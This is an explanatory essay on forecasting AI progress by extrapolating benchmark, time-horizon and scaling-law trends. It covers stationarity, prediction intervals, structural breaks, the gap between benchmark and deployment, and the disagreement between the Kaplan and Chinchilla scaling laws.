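# Extrapolating AI benchmark and scaling trends: what must stay constant, and how forecasters test it

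## What is being projected, and what does stationarity mean?

Trend extrapolation is a forecasting method that fits a curve to past measurements and extends it beyond the last of them. In artificial intelligence (AI), the measurements describe how capable the models are or how much computing power went into them, and forecasters use the extended curves to estimate when models will reach some level of ability. The method needs no theory of how the models work, but it does need something about the past to stay the same. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, write that trend extrapolation "assumes continuity" and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Statisticians have a stricter term than continuity, stationarity, which makes it possible to say exactly what a given forecast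 holds constant.

### The curves that forecasters extend

One family of curves plots training loss against training compute. Training loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers train models of several sizes, fit a formula called a scaling law to their losses, and use it to predict the loss of models larger than any they have trained. The curve doesn't include dates, so a forecast for a particular year also requires a curve of compute against time. Sarma and colleagues report that training compute for frontier models, those among the most capable when released, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010.

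Other forecasters plot AI models' benchmark results against their release dates. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several frontier models by 2024. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so scores on any single test soon level off. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, addresses this by estimating one score per model from many benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024.

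The best-known curve, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, plots task length against release date. Its vertical axis shows the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

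When results are plotted against the date instead of an input such as compute, the date stands in for everything developers did in the meantime, including the chips they bought, the methods they invented and the people they hired. If these start to grow at a different pace, the curve can bend even though models respond to compute as they did before.

### What a straight line means

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than the equal additions of an ordinary axis, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. A quantity that doubles every period therefore follows a straight line when plotted against time. If the base-2 logarithm of a quantity at time t is a + bt, the quantity is 2ᵃ × 2ᵇᵗ. It grows exponentially, with b doublings per unit of time and a doubling time of 1/b. A quantity with a doubling time of seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and compute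 that grows fourfold a year has a doubling time of six months.

Exponential growth like this is common in technology. The usual comparison is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Even so, the regularity of METR's chart surprised the people who made it. "We definitely weren't expecting it to be such a clear trend", METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in The Indian Express.

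Scaling laws are plotted with logarithms on both axes, where a straight line represents a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute cuts the loss by the same fraction. In its simplest form the loss is L = A × C^(−α), where C is compute and A and α are constants. If compute grows exponentially, as C = C₀ × e^(gt), then L = A × C₀^(−α) × e^(−αgt), so loss falls exponentially over time at the rate αg. A dated forecast of loss therefore depends on both α, which researchers estimate from training experiments, and g, which depends on budgets and chip factories, and either can change without the other.

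The ECI uses a linear axis, so a straight line means a gain of the same number of points every year. It is harder to say whether 14 points now represent as much progress as 14 points did two years ago. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing of the index, much as they do for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Raw test scores have the same problem. Moving from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are equal steps in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), a scale statisticians often use for test results, but they are not necessarily equal steps in ability.

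This objection seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from a straight ECI line. It applies when a forecaster treats points per year as the speed at which ability grows. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of the index itself, because predicting next year's score requires only that the series behave regularly on its own scale, whatever the points mean.

### Stationarity, for a series that grows

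OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, defines a stationary time series as one whose statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. Under strict stationarity, a run of consecutive observations of any given length has the same joint probability distribution wherever it begins. Weak stationarity requires only a constant mean, a constant variance, and a covariance between two observations that depends solely on the gap between them.

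No AI capability series comes close to meeting either version, because its mean keeps rising and a series with a trend is by definition not stationary. Forecasters instead assume that the series becomes stationary once they transform it, typically by taking logarithms and removing the growth. According to *Stationarity and differencing*, a set of course notes from Duke University, most statistical forecasting methods rest on an assumption of this kind. In the textbook's example, Google's share price in 2015 was not stationary, but its daily changes were. For AI, the corresponding claim is that the growth rate and the behaviour of the errors stay constant while the level rises.

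There are two standard ways to write that down. Let yₜ be the logarithm of the capability at time t. A fixed trend with stationary errors is

yₜ = a + bt + eₜ

where eₜ is an error drawn from the same distribution each period. (In the simplest case, which the rest of this section uses, the errors are also independent of each other.) A model that lands far above the line has no influence on where later models land, and the best forecast for next year goes straight back to the line. This would be a sensible description if most of the scatter came from measurement, say because one model happened to suit the test.

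A random walk with drift is

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + nₜ

Here the series moves by an average step b plus a random shock nₜ each period. The shock is permanent because each step starts from where the last one ended, so the best forecast starts from the latest observation instead of the fitted line. If the scatter comes from discoveries, this looks like the better description, because a laboratory that finds a more efficient training method does not lose it the following quarter.

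Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, faced the same choice when forecasting the costs of 53 technologies. They argue for the random walk, which on average gave more accurate forecasts than the fixed trend, especially over short periods. Their series often had only 15 or 20 points, far too few for the statistical tests that distinguish permanent shocks from temporary ones, so they pooled the forecast errors of all the technologies. AI forecasters also have short series (METR's begins in 2019), but they don't have 53 comparable histories to pool. AI data very likely contain both permanent shocks to the underlying level and temporary measurement errors.

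### How much the choice matters

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings per quarter. This is the spread of each observation around the line in the fixed-trend model, and the spread of each quarter's shock in the random walk. Suppose also that the forecaster knows the slope b exactly. That is never true, but *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a set of teaching notes, makes the same simplification to isolate the effect of the errors.

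Around a fixed trend, only the error in the target quarter matters. The 95% range is ±1.96 × 0.5, or ±0.98 doublings, which is about a factor of 2 either way. This range is the same for next quarter as for ten years from now. Under the random walk, a forecast h quarters ahead accumulates h independent shocks. Their variances add, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of h and the range becomes ±0.98 × √h doublings. At 16 quarters, the range is four times as wide as at one quarter, ±3.92 doublings, or a factor of about 15 either way.

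| Quarters ahead | 95% range around a fixed trend | 95% range under a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2 either way | factor of 2 either way |
| 4 | factor of 2 | factor of 3.9 |
| 8 | factor of 2 | factor of 6.8 |
| 16 | factor of 2 | factor of 15 |

For example, suppose the capability is a task length that starts at one hour, exactly on the trend, and doubles every two quarters. Both models fit the same line to the same data, so both give a central forecast of 256 hours after four years. Under the fixed trend, the 95% range is roughly 130 to 505 hours, or three weeks to three months of full-time work. Under the random walk, it is roughly 17 to 3,900 hours, or two working days to about two working years.

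Uncertainty about the slope widens the range further. In Farmer and Lafond's formula for a random walk with drift, the expected squared error τ steps ahead is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where m is the number of past steps used to estimate the slope. The τ term comes from accumulating shocks and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated slope. With 16 quarters of history and a forecast 16 quarters ahead, the two terms are equal, so the variance doubles and the factor of 15 becomes about 47. A small-sample correction widens the range again. Published ranges may still be too narrow. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned that prediction intervals tend to be, because models often predict new data less accurately than their fit to the old data would suggest.

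### When the rule itself changes

None of these ranges allows for a change in b. A structural break is a date at which the rule generating a series changes, for example when its growth rate doubles. Unlike a large shock in a random walk, which moves the level once and leaves the growth rate unchanged, a break in the slope causes an error that grows every year forecasters keep using the old line.

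AI data may already contain a change in trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rise in the best ECI score at about 8 points a year before the change and about 15 after it, but describes estimates from before 2023 as very uncertain. A forecaster who extended the older trend from April 2024 would have been about 14 points too low after two years at the new pace.

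The date of such a break depends partly on the analyst's choices. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that its method looks for a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might be more gradual. The way the data series is constructed also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted eight different shapes, including a single straight line, and in one version of the data interpolated between record-setting models, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Forecasting can still work when a trend has breaks. Farmer and Lafond had several clear breaks in their cost data and judged them neither large enough nor common enough to defeat their method, though findings about the prices of products such as polystyrene may not apply to language models.

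### A later date and a different setting

So far, this section has covered change over time, where next year's models take the same test. Many people who consult AI forecasts want to know how models will perform in deployment, with real users, budgets, tools and consequences. This change of setting can make a prediction wrong even if no time passes. A forecaster could predict the 2028 score on a programming benchmark perfectly and still not know how often the same model will repair a company's own software. A company that has measured the current gap between test and use still has no forecast of next year's gap.

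One way a setting can change is what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the chance of success on each kind of case stays the same. For example, a driver might complete 99% of trips on dry roads without incident and 90% of trips on icy ones. In a town where 5% of trips are icy, something goes wrong on about 1.5% of all trips. If the driver moves to a town where half the trips are icy, that rises to 5.5%, even though the driver is as good as before. In the same way, results on a benchmark full of tidy, well-specified problems can mislead about how a model will perform in an office where most problems are neither tidy nor well specified.

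In concept shift, the cases stay the same but what counts as success changes. For example, code written by an AI model might pass a benchmark's automatic tests, but a reviewer at a software firm might reject the same code because nobody else on the team could maintain it.

A projection into deployment has to extrapolate from this year's models to later ones and from the test to the job. These two steps interact because people give better models harder work, so the mix of tasks in use changes while the benchmark's stays fixed. Deployment and its effects can also come later than the capability itself. Sarma and colleagues treat the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and its measurable effect on society as separate forecasting targets. They note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after initial adoption.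 But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

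## What has to stay constant for a benchmark trend to hold in deployment?

Developers spend money on chips and researchers, and the result is models that score higher on benchmarks and that people then put to work. A forecaster who extends a benchmark trend and reads a date for real work off it relies on every step of this chain. Six things have to hold:

1. Inputs such as compute, money and research effort keep growing at the same rate.
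2. The same growth in inputs keeps buying the same gain in capability.
3. The fitted curve has the right shape beyond the data.
4. The benchmark keeps its scale, so that a given score means the same thing in every year.
5. Forecasters choose the models they measure in the same way throughout.
6. The relation between test results and results in real use stays constant, or changes in a known way.

Some of these conditions can fail without changing the trend. In the scaling-law notation of the previous section, loss falls over time at the rate αg, where g is the growth rate of compute and α describes the return on it. If g halves while α doubles, loss keeps falling at the same rate. Sarma and colleagues raise the similar possibility that AI systems may automate more and more of AI research without speeding it up, because the extra automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace. A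 steady trend is therefore evidence about inputs and returns combined, and doesn't show that either was steady.

The shape of the curve matters most when forecasting distant dates. According to a METR note (2026) by a main contributor to its time-horizon study, an AI system that could do everything people can do would arguably succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so on this argument growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate programming, includes a parameter for how sharply growth speeds up. Changing that parameter alone can move the forecast for the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050, according to the note, and there is little data for estimating it.

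An error in a benchmark's scale doesn't change the slope of the trend if it affects every task by the same proportion. For example, METR uses a geometric mean to average the times that several people took on a task, and an arithmetic mean would make those averages about 25% longer. If every task's time rose by that much, the whole trend line would move up by about a third of a doubling, but its slope would stay the same. However, most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated times, not human timings. If those estimates are too high or too low on average, the error mainly affects the newest models, because they are the ones that can do long tasks. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this point and warned that such an error could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

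A change in how forecasters choose models can also look like progress. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public leaderboard, and released a substantially different version. They also report that independent evaluators often obtain much lower scores than developers do. If a data series switched from independent scores to developers' scores, it would jump even if the models were no better.

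A benchmark trend can continue even if the relation between benchmark scores and performance in deployment changes, so the chart won't show the problem. Benchmark tasks are tidier than much real work and tend to require little prior knowledge of a codebase, according to METR's note. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's own paper lists five "systematic differences" between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring.

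### The projection as a formula

Suppose a model's time horizon on a benchmark is H today and doubles every d months. After t months it is H × 2^(t/d). Let G be the transfer gap, the ratio between the task length a model handles on the benchmark and the length it handles in real work at the same success rate. The horizon in real work is then H × 2^(t/d) / G. Setting this equal to a target length T and solving for t gives

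date = today + d × log₂(T × G / H)

In an invented example, the benchmark horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and an employer wants to hand over 160-hour projects, each about a month of full-time work. With no gap (G = 1), the horizon has to grow fourfold, which takes two doublings, or 7.2 months.

If the gap is a constant 32-fold, a model that handles 40-hour tasks on the benchmark handles only 1.25-hour tasks at work. Reaching 160-hour tasks at work then takes 128-fold growth, which is seven doublings, or 25.2 months. The gap accounts for five of those doublings, or 18 months.

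If the gap doubles every 12 months, the real-work horizon grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon. The benchmark horizon grows by 1/3.6 doublings a month and the gap by 1/12, so the real-work horizon grows by the difference, about 0.194 doublings a month. It therefore doubles about every 5.1 months, and seven doublings take 36 months. If the gap instead halved every 12 months, the real-work horizon would grow faster than the benchmark horizon.

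| Transfer gap | Doubling time in real work | Time until 160-hour projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 32-fold, constant | 3.6 months | 25.2 months |
| 32-fold, doubling every 12 months | 5.1 months | 36 months |
| 32-fold, halving every 12 months | 2.8 months | 19.4 months |

A constant gap delays the forecast date by the same amount for every target, but a changing gap alters the slope of the trend, which matters more for longer targets. For a project 16 times as long, the constant gap still adds 18 months, while the delay from the growing gap rises from about 29 months to 35. Forecasters need to measure the gap on at least two dates to tell these cases apart, since a single measurement of 32 is compatible with all of them.

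The formula also requires H and T to be in the same units, and a task's length depends on who does it. METR tested models on issues from one of its own code repositories, and *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* reports that outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long on them as the repository's maintainers. A forecaster who measures H in outsiders' hours and T in maintainers' hours has to include that difference in G.

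The success rate has to match as well. Epoch AI notes that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more, and that raising the required rate from 50% to 80% reduced one model's horizon from about an hour to about 15 minutes. In the invented example, a fourfold reduction in H would add another 7.2 months. According to METR's note, fitting a horizon at 99% would require a much larger and better benchmark, with around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths.

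### When people act on a regularity

The transfer gap can change because people respond to the benchmark. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a statistical relationship estimated from past behaviour can fail once a government bases its policy on it.

One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists read it as a trade-off, in which a government could buy more employment with more inflation. In Lucas's model, a seller who sees the price of their goods rise can't immediately tell whether those goods are in demand or all prices are going up, and so produces somewhat more. Output exceeds its normal level only when inflation exceeds what sellers expected:

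output above normal = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose k is 0.5 and sellers expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist with data from a period when expectations stayed at 2% would find a reliable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then keeps inflation at 4% permanently, sellers come to expect 4%, and output returns to normal. The slope, k, can also fall when the general price level becomes more volatile, because sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less.

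Lucas directed his conclusion at attempts to compare policies, and considered it "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts. He also thought that parameters could drift for reasons other than people's reactions. He thought a random walk probably describes technological change in production well, and Farmer and Lafond later took a similar view of technology costs.

In AI, the people who react are mainly developers. METR's note observes that any task that can be graded automatically can also become a training environment, and that developers train their models extensively on such tasks. A benchmark designer who wants gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance more or less has to build more realistic environments than the labs do. A score that once indicated general programming ability may come to indicate practice on similar problems. Sarma and colleagues discuss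 this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

People can also preserve a trend by acting on it. Sarma and colleagues recount how Moore's law began as an observation and became a shared plan, which the Semiconductor Industry Association used as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the curve. AI forecasts could work in the same way by attracting money and talent, or could provoke regulation that slows development. So the Lucas critique gives a reason to expect a trend to change, but not a way to tell in which direction. A forecast of next spring's benchmark scores is the kind Lucas considered fairly safe, but a forecast of scores if governments capped training compute is not, because developers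 would change how they use the compute they have.

### Why forecasts fail

Lucas was concerned with what happens after a change of policy, while the econometricians David Hendry and Michael Clements studied why ordinary economic forecasts go wrong. *Economic Forecasting* (Hendry and Clements, 2001) begins with two textbook assumptions: the model represents the economy well, and the economy's structure stays roughly constant. If both held, the best model of the past would generally produce the best forecasts, and past errors would be a good guide to future ones. The forecasting record contradicts this, so Hendry and Clements assume instead that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies both evolve and suddenly shift.

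They list nine sources of forecast error, including poor estimates, bad data and accumulated random shocks, and conclude that shifts in a model's deterministic terms do the most damage. These are the terms whose future values the forecaster takes as known, such as a constant level or a straight-line trend. Leaving out a relevant variable usually does less harm. If that variable keeps fluctuating around the same average, the model's constant absorbs the average, and the remaining errors tend to cancel out. But when the level or trend shifts, the errors all go in the same direction until someone changes the model.

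This is a problem for anyone extending a benchmark trend, which consists of little besides a level and a slope. Clements and Hendry (1998), in *Forecasting economic processes*, warn that a model's fit may be a poor guide to its forecasts when its parameters don't stay constant. A close fit to past data, including the straight line on METR's chart, is therefore only modest reassurance about the forecast.

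A partial remedy is to forecast from recent changes instead of from a line through the whole history. Suppose a capability has grown by two doublings a year for a long time and then begins to grow by three. A forecaster who keeps extending the old line is one doubling too low after a year, two after two years, and so on. A forecaster who instead adds the past year's growth to the latest score each year is one doubling too low in the first year and correct from then on. However, this second method is more sensitive to noise. If the scatter in the data is pure measurement error, its errors have a standard deviation √6, or about 2.4, times as large as those of someone who knows the true, unchanging trend.

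Hendry and Clements report that such simple methods tend to beat econometric systems in forecasting competitions, although Stock and Watson found that predicting no change did relatively poorly. The forecast horizon also seems to matter. In a comparison by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen, which Hendry and Clements also cite, simple extrapolation beat the Norwegian central bank's model up to four quarters ahead, but the bank's model was more accurate at twelve quarters.

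Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, rejected the Lucas critique as an explanation of forecast failure. He simulated a two-variable economy over 120 periods. Halfway through, he reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients that linked each period to the next, while keeping the averages the same. In 1,000 runs, standard tests detected the break less than a quarter of the time. He concluded that forecasts fail because levels shift rather than because people's reactions change.

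But the same experiment supports Lucas's warning about policy. Forecasts can remain unbiased after the relationships inside a system have changed, and those relationships determine the effects of a new policy. An AI trend that has predicted scores well for years could still mispredict the effect of doubling research budgets or restricting chip sales.

### Reasoning from task difficulty

Hendry and Clements dealt with quantities that economists had measured for years, whereas Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, is more concerned with abilities that AI doesn't have yet. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), he accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that it can't do at all, he argues that forecasters should reason from the difficulty of the task. Extrapolation struggles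 with these tasks because, in the projection formula, the projected date moves later without limit as H approaches zero, whatever the doubling time.

Erdil's evidence is a series of past mistakes. In an influential 2013 economics paper on how easily different jobs could be computerised, Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to specify the procedure. Shortly afterwards, deep learning produced systems that needed no such specification. Economists later described AI as a technology for cheap prediction, and then it began to generate text and images. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

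Erdil makes the same objection to Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Roughly, Acemoglu takes the 20% of US tasks (by wages) that language models could affect, assumes that 23% of those are worth automating, and applies a cost saving of about 15% to each. That saving is equivalent to a productivity gain of about 17.6% on 4.6% of tasks, or about 0.8% overall. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology he summarises as "LLMs, but better". However, he expects AI to take on many tasks that present systems can't perform.

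These examples are weaker evidence against benchmark trends than they may seem, because none of these authors extended a measured capability curve. They assumed that AI would keep doing the same kinds of things. A related problem does affect measured curves, though. According to METR's note, its staff mostly create tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, which METR acknowledges could introduce selection bias. Tasks that look out of reach are less likely to be included.

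As an alternative, Erdil uses the human brain as proof of what is sufficient. He estimates that a network could match it with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run, 10²⁴ FLOP to train, as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime, and a good enough learning algorithm. For most tasks, developers already have everything except the algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP of search, by his estimate, while humanity has used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. He treats every order of magnitude in between as equally likely to be the amount required. If cumulative compute grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders, which gives around a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% for uncertainty about the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

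This calculation works where a trend line gives no answer, but its assumptions are much harder to check. If the upper limit were 10³⁵ instead of 10⁴⁵, the same method would give between 33% and 60% before any discount. Sarma and colleagues add that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude.

Erdil's approach better predicts which tasks will be hard. He relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with perception and movement, which people find easy, and do well at abstract reasoning, which people find difficult. He therefore expects scientific reasoning to be relatively exposed to automation. The results in METR's note fit this pattern. Time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception.

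Reasoning from difficulty can also lengthen a forecast. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), published seven weeks later, gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work. Erdil asks which trend forecasters should extend, since no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote jobs. He uses the revenue of Nvidia, the chip maker, with a threshold of about $20 trillion a year, roughly what the world's remote workers might earn. Revenue would reach that threshold in seven or eight years if it grew exponentially, but would take centuries if it stayed on the straight line it had followed since early 2023. Erdil picks a path in between, partly because internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. He also expects AI to need about as much computing power as the human brains it replaces.

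A defender of trend lines can reply that Erdil discounts measured progress too heavily. In *AI Timelines*, a debate moderated by Habryka, Erdil's median for automating 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years and Daniel Kokotajlo's was four. Erdil thought Kokotajlo's forecast left too little room for things going wrong. Kokotajlo answered that past trends already include the delays engineers faced, so it makes no sense to halve the slope of Moore's law because projects usually run late.

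METR's note defends the trend differently, arguing that the slope is more trustworthy than any single point. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope, because later horizons are thousands of times longer. The note still estimates a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and projects a one-month horizon in 2030. However, it reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, while the long-run rate implies less than threefold growth. Measurement error could account for some of the difference, but if growth has sped up, the long-run line has the kind of slope error that Hendry and Clements warn about, and its projected dates are too late.

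Kokotajlo's argument is convincing for the benchmark itself but doesn't cover deployment, because a benchmark series doesn't include the delays that come after a model is finished. In the same debate, he agreed that commercial applications had arrived more slowly than he expected. A forecaster who wants to allow for more delay of this kind should include it in G or add it separately, and leave d unchanged.

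## Can small training runs predict what larger ones will do?

An AI company's researchers can test a scaling law by training a much larger model with the same data and methods and checking whether its results fall on the predicted curve. This is the most direct test of whether extra compute keeps producing the same gain. People outside the company have to wait for its next model. Predictions of training loss have often been accurate, though they become less reliable over long extrapolations. Predictions of scores on individual tasks have been much less accurate.

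### A formula for training loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that most later work uses. It applies to a language model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that has trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It is above zero because even a perfect predictor would often be unsure of the next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink. The simple power law L = A × C^(−α) has no floor like E. When the formula includes E, only the loss above E shrinks by a constant fraction with each doubling of compute,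 provided that researchers divide the compute well between model size and data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained a model named Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

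A loss of 1.974 means the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 14%, on geometric average. Using the usual approximation for training compute, 6 × N × D, Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Making the model and dataset each ten times larger would take a hundred times as much compute and lower the predicted loss to 1.886.

Such small differences in loss can matter a lot. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute as Chinchilla. The formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher, less than 0.03 above Chinchilla's. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

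### Why Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed

Two years before Chinchilla, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported smooth power laws linking loss to model size, data and compute, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as compute (C) grows, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By their estimate, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute should train a model about 155 times larger on about 6.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found both exponents to be close to 0.5, which means the model and the dataset should each be about 32 times larger. The earlier advice had influenced real models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Chinchilla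 trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, and developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then gradually lower it. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. Partway through a long run, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than it would have been at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. This made training on less data look less effective than it was.

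It was a plausible explanation, but it turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs. They began with a close imitation of Kaplan's setup and changed one thing after another. Kaplan's exponent for model size was 0.88 before a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each step, so that was the figure to reproduce. On a dataset of web pages, the exponent fell as follows:

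| Change, added in turn | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimiser for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The decay that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed accounts for only 0.03 of the difference. The other changes matter because they affect small models most. Leaving out the last layer, for example, understates compute by roughly 10% for the larger models but 90% for the smallest. An error that shrinks with scale changes the slope of the curve that researchers extrapolate.

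Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two results to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers a model works with. These make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but a negligible share of a very large one. When Pearce and Song applied Chinchilla's formula to the model sizes Kaplan had used and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out embeddings, so the same training runs can seem to support either piece of advice.

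The type of data mattered less for this question. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code, as long as the models didn't see the same text repeatedly. However, a law for the best model size is only useful to developers who want the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. With Chinchilla's compute, a 7-billion-parameter model could train on 14 trillion tokens, and the corrected formula gives it a loss of 2.03, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. A forecaster who predicts loss from compute alone therefore assumes that developers will keep the same ratio of data to parameters.

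### How far the curve can go

The formula's constants are hard to estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. One reason was that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Another was that the fitting software had stopped before it found the best fit. Stopping early also made the estimates look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for one exponent, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would take about 600,000 training runs.

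For Chinchilla, the unrounded original constants give a loss of 1.92, and the corrected ones give 1.97. With unlimited parameters and data, the predicted loss is just the constant E, which is 1.69 with the original constants and 1.82 with the corrected ones. The gap grows because the predicted loss depends increasingly on E as the other terms shrink, and small models' losses are too far above E for it to be measured directly.

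Better software only partly solves this. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from earlier papers and looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure hadn't found the best fit. But in an artificial dataset, the estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

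This is a serious problem for forecasting when models will reach a given loss. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 14 in compute is nearly two years of growth, and a factor of 146 is about three and a half. The problem is smaller when forecasting a particular model's loss, because training with 14 times Chinchilla's compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.06. A forecast can therefore be nearly right about the loss and badly wrong about the compute needed to reach it.

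OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successful forecast of a large model's loss from much smaller training runs. OpenAI fitted a curve with only three constants (a floor, a coefficient and an exponent) to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a collection of its own code, and the prediction was very accurate. But OpenAI had also designed its training methods to behave predictably at different scales, which avoids many of the problems that made Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results differ. The report gives too little detail for outsiders to check how much the result depended on those methods.

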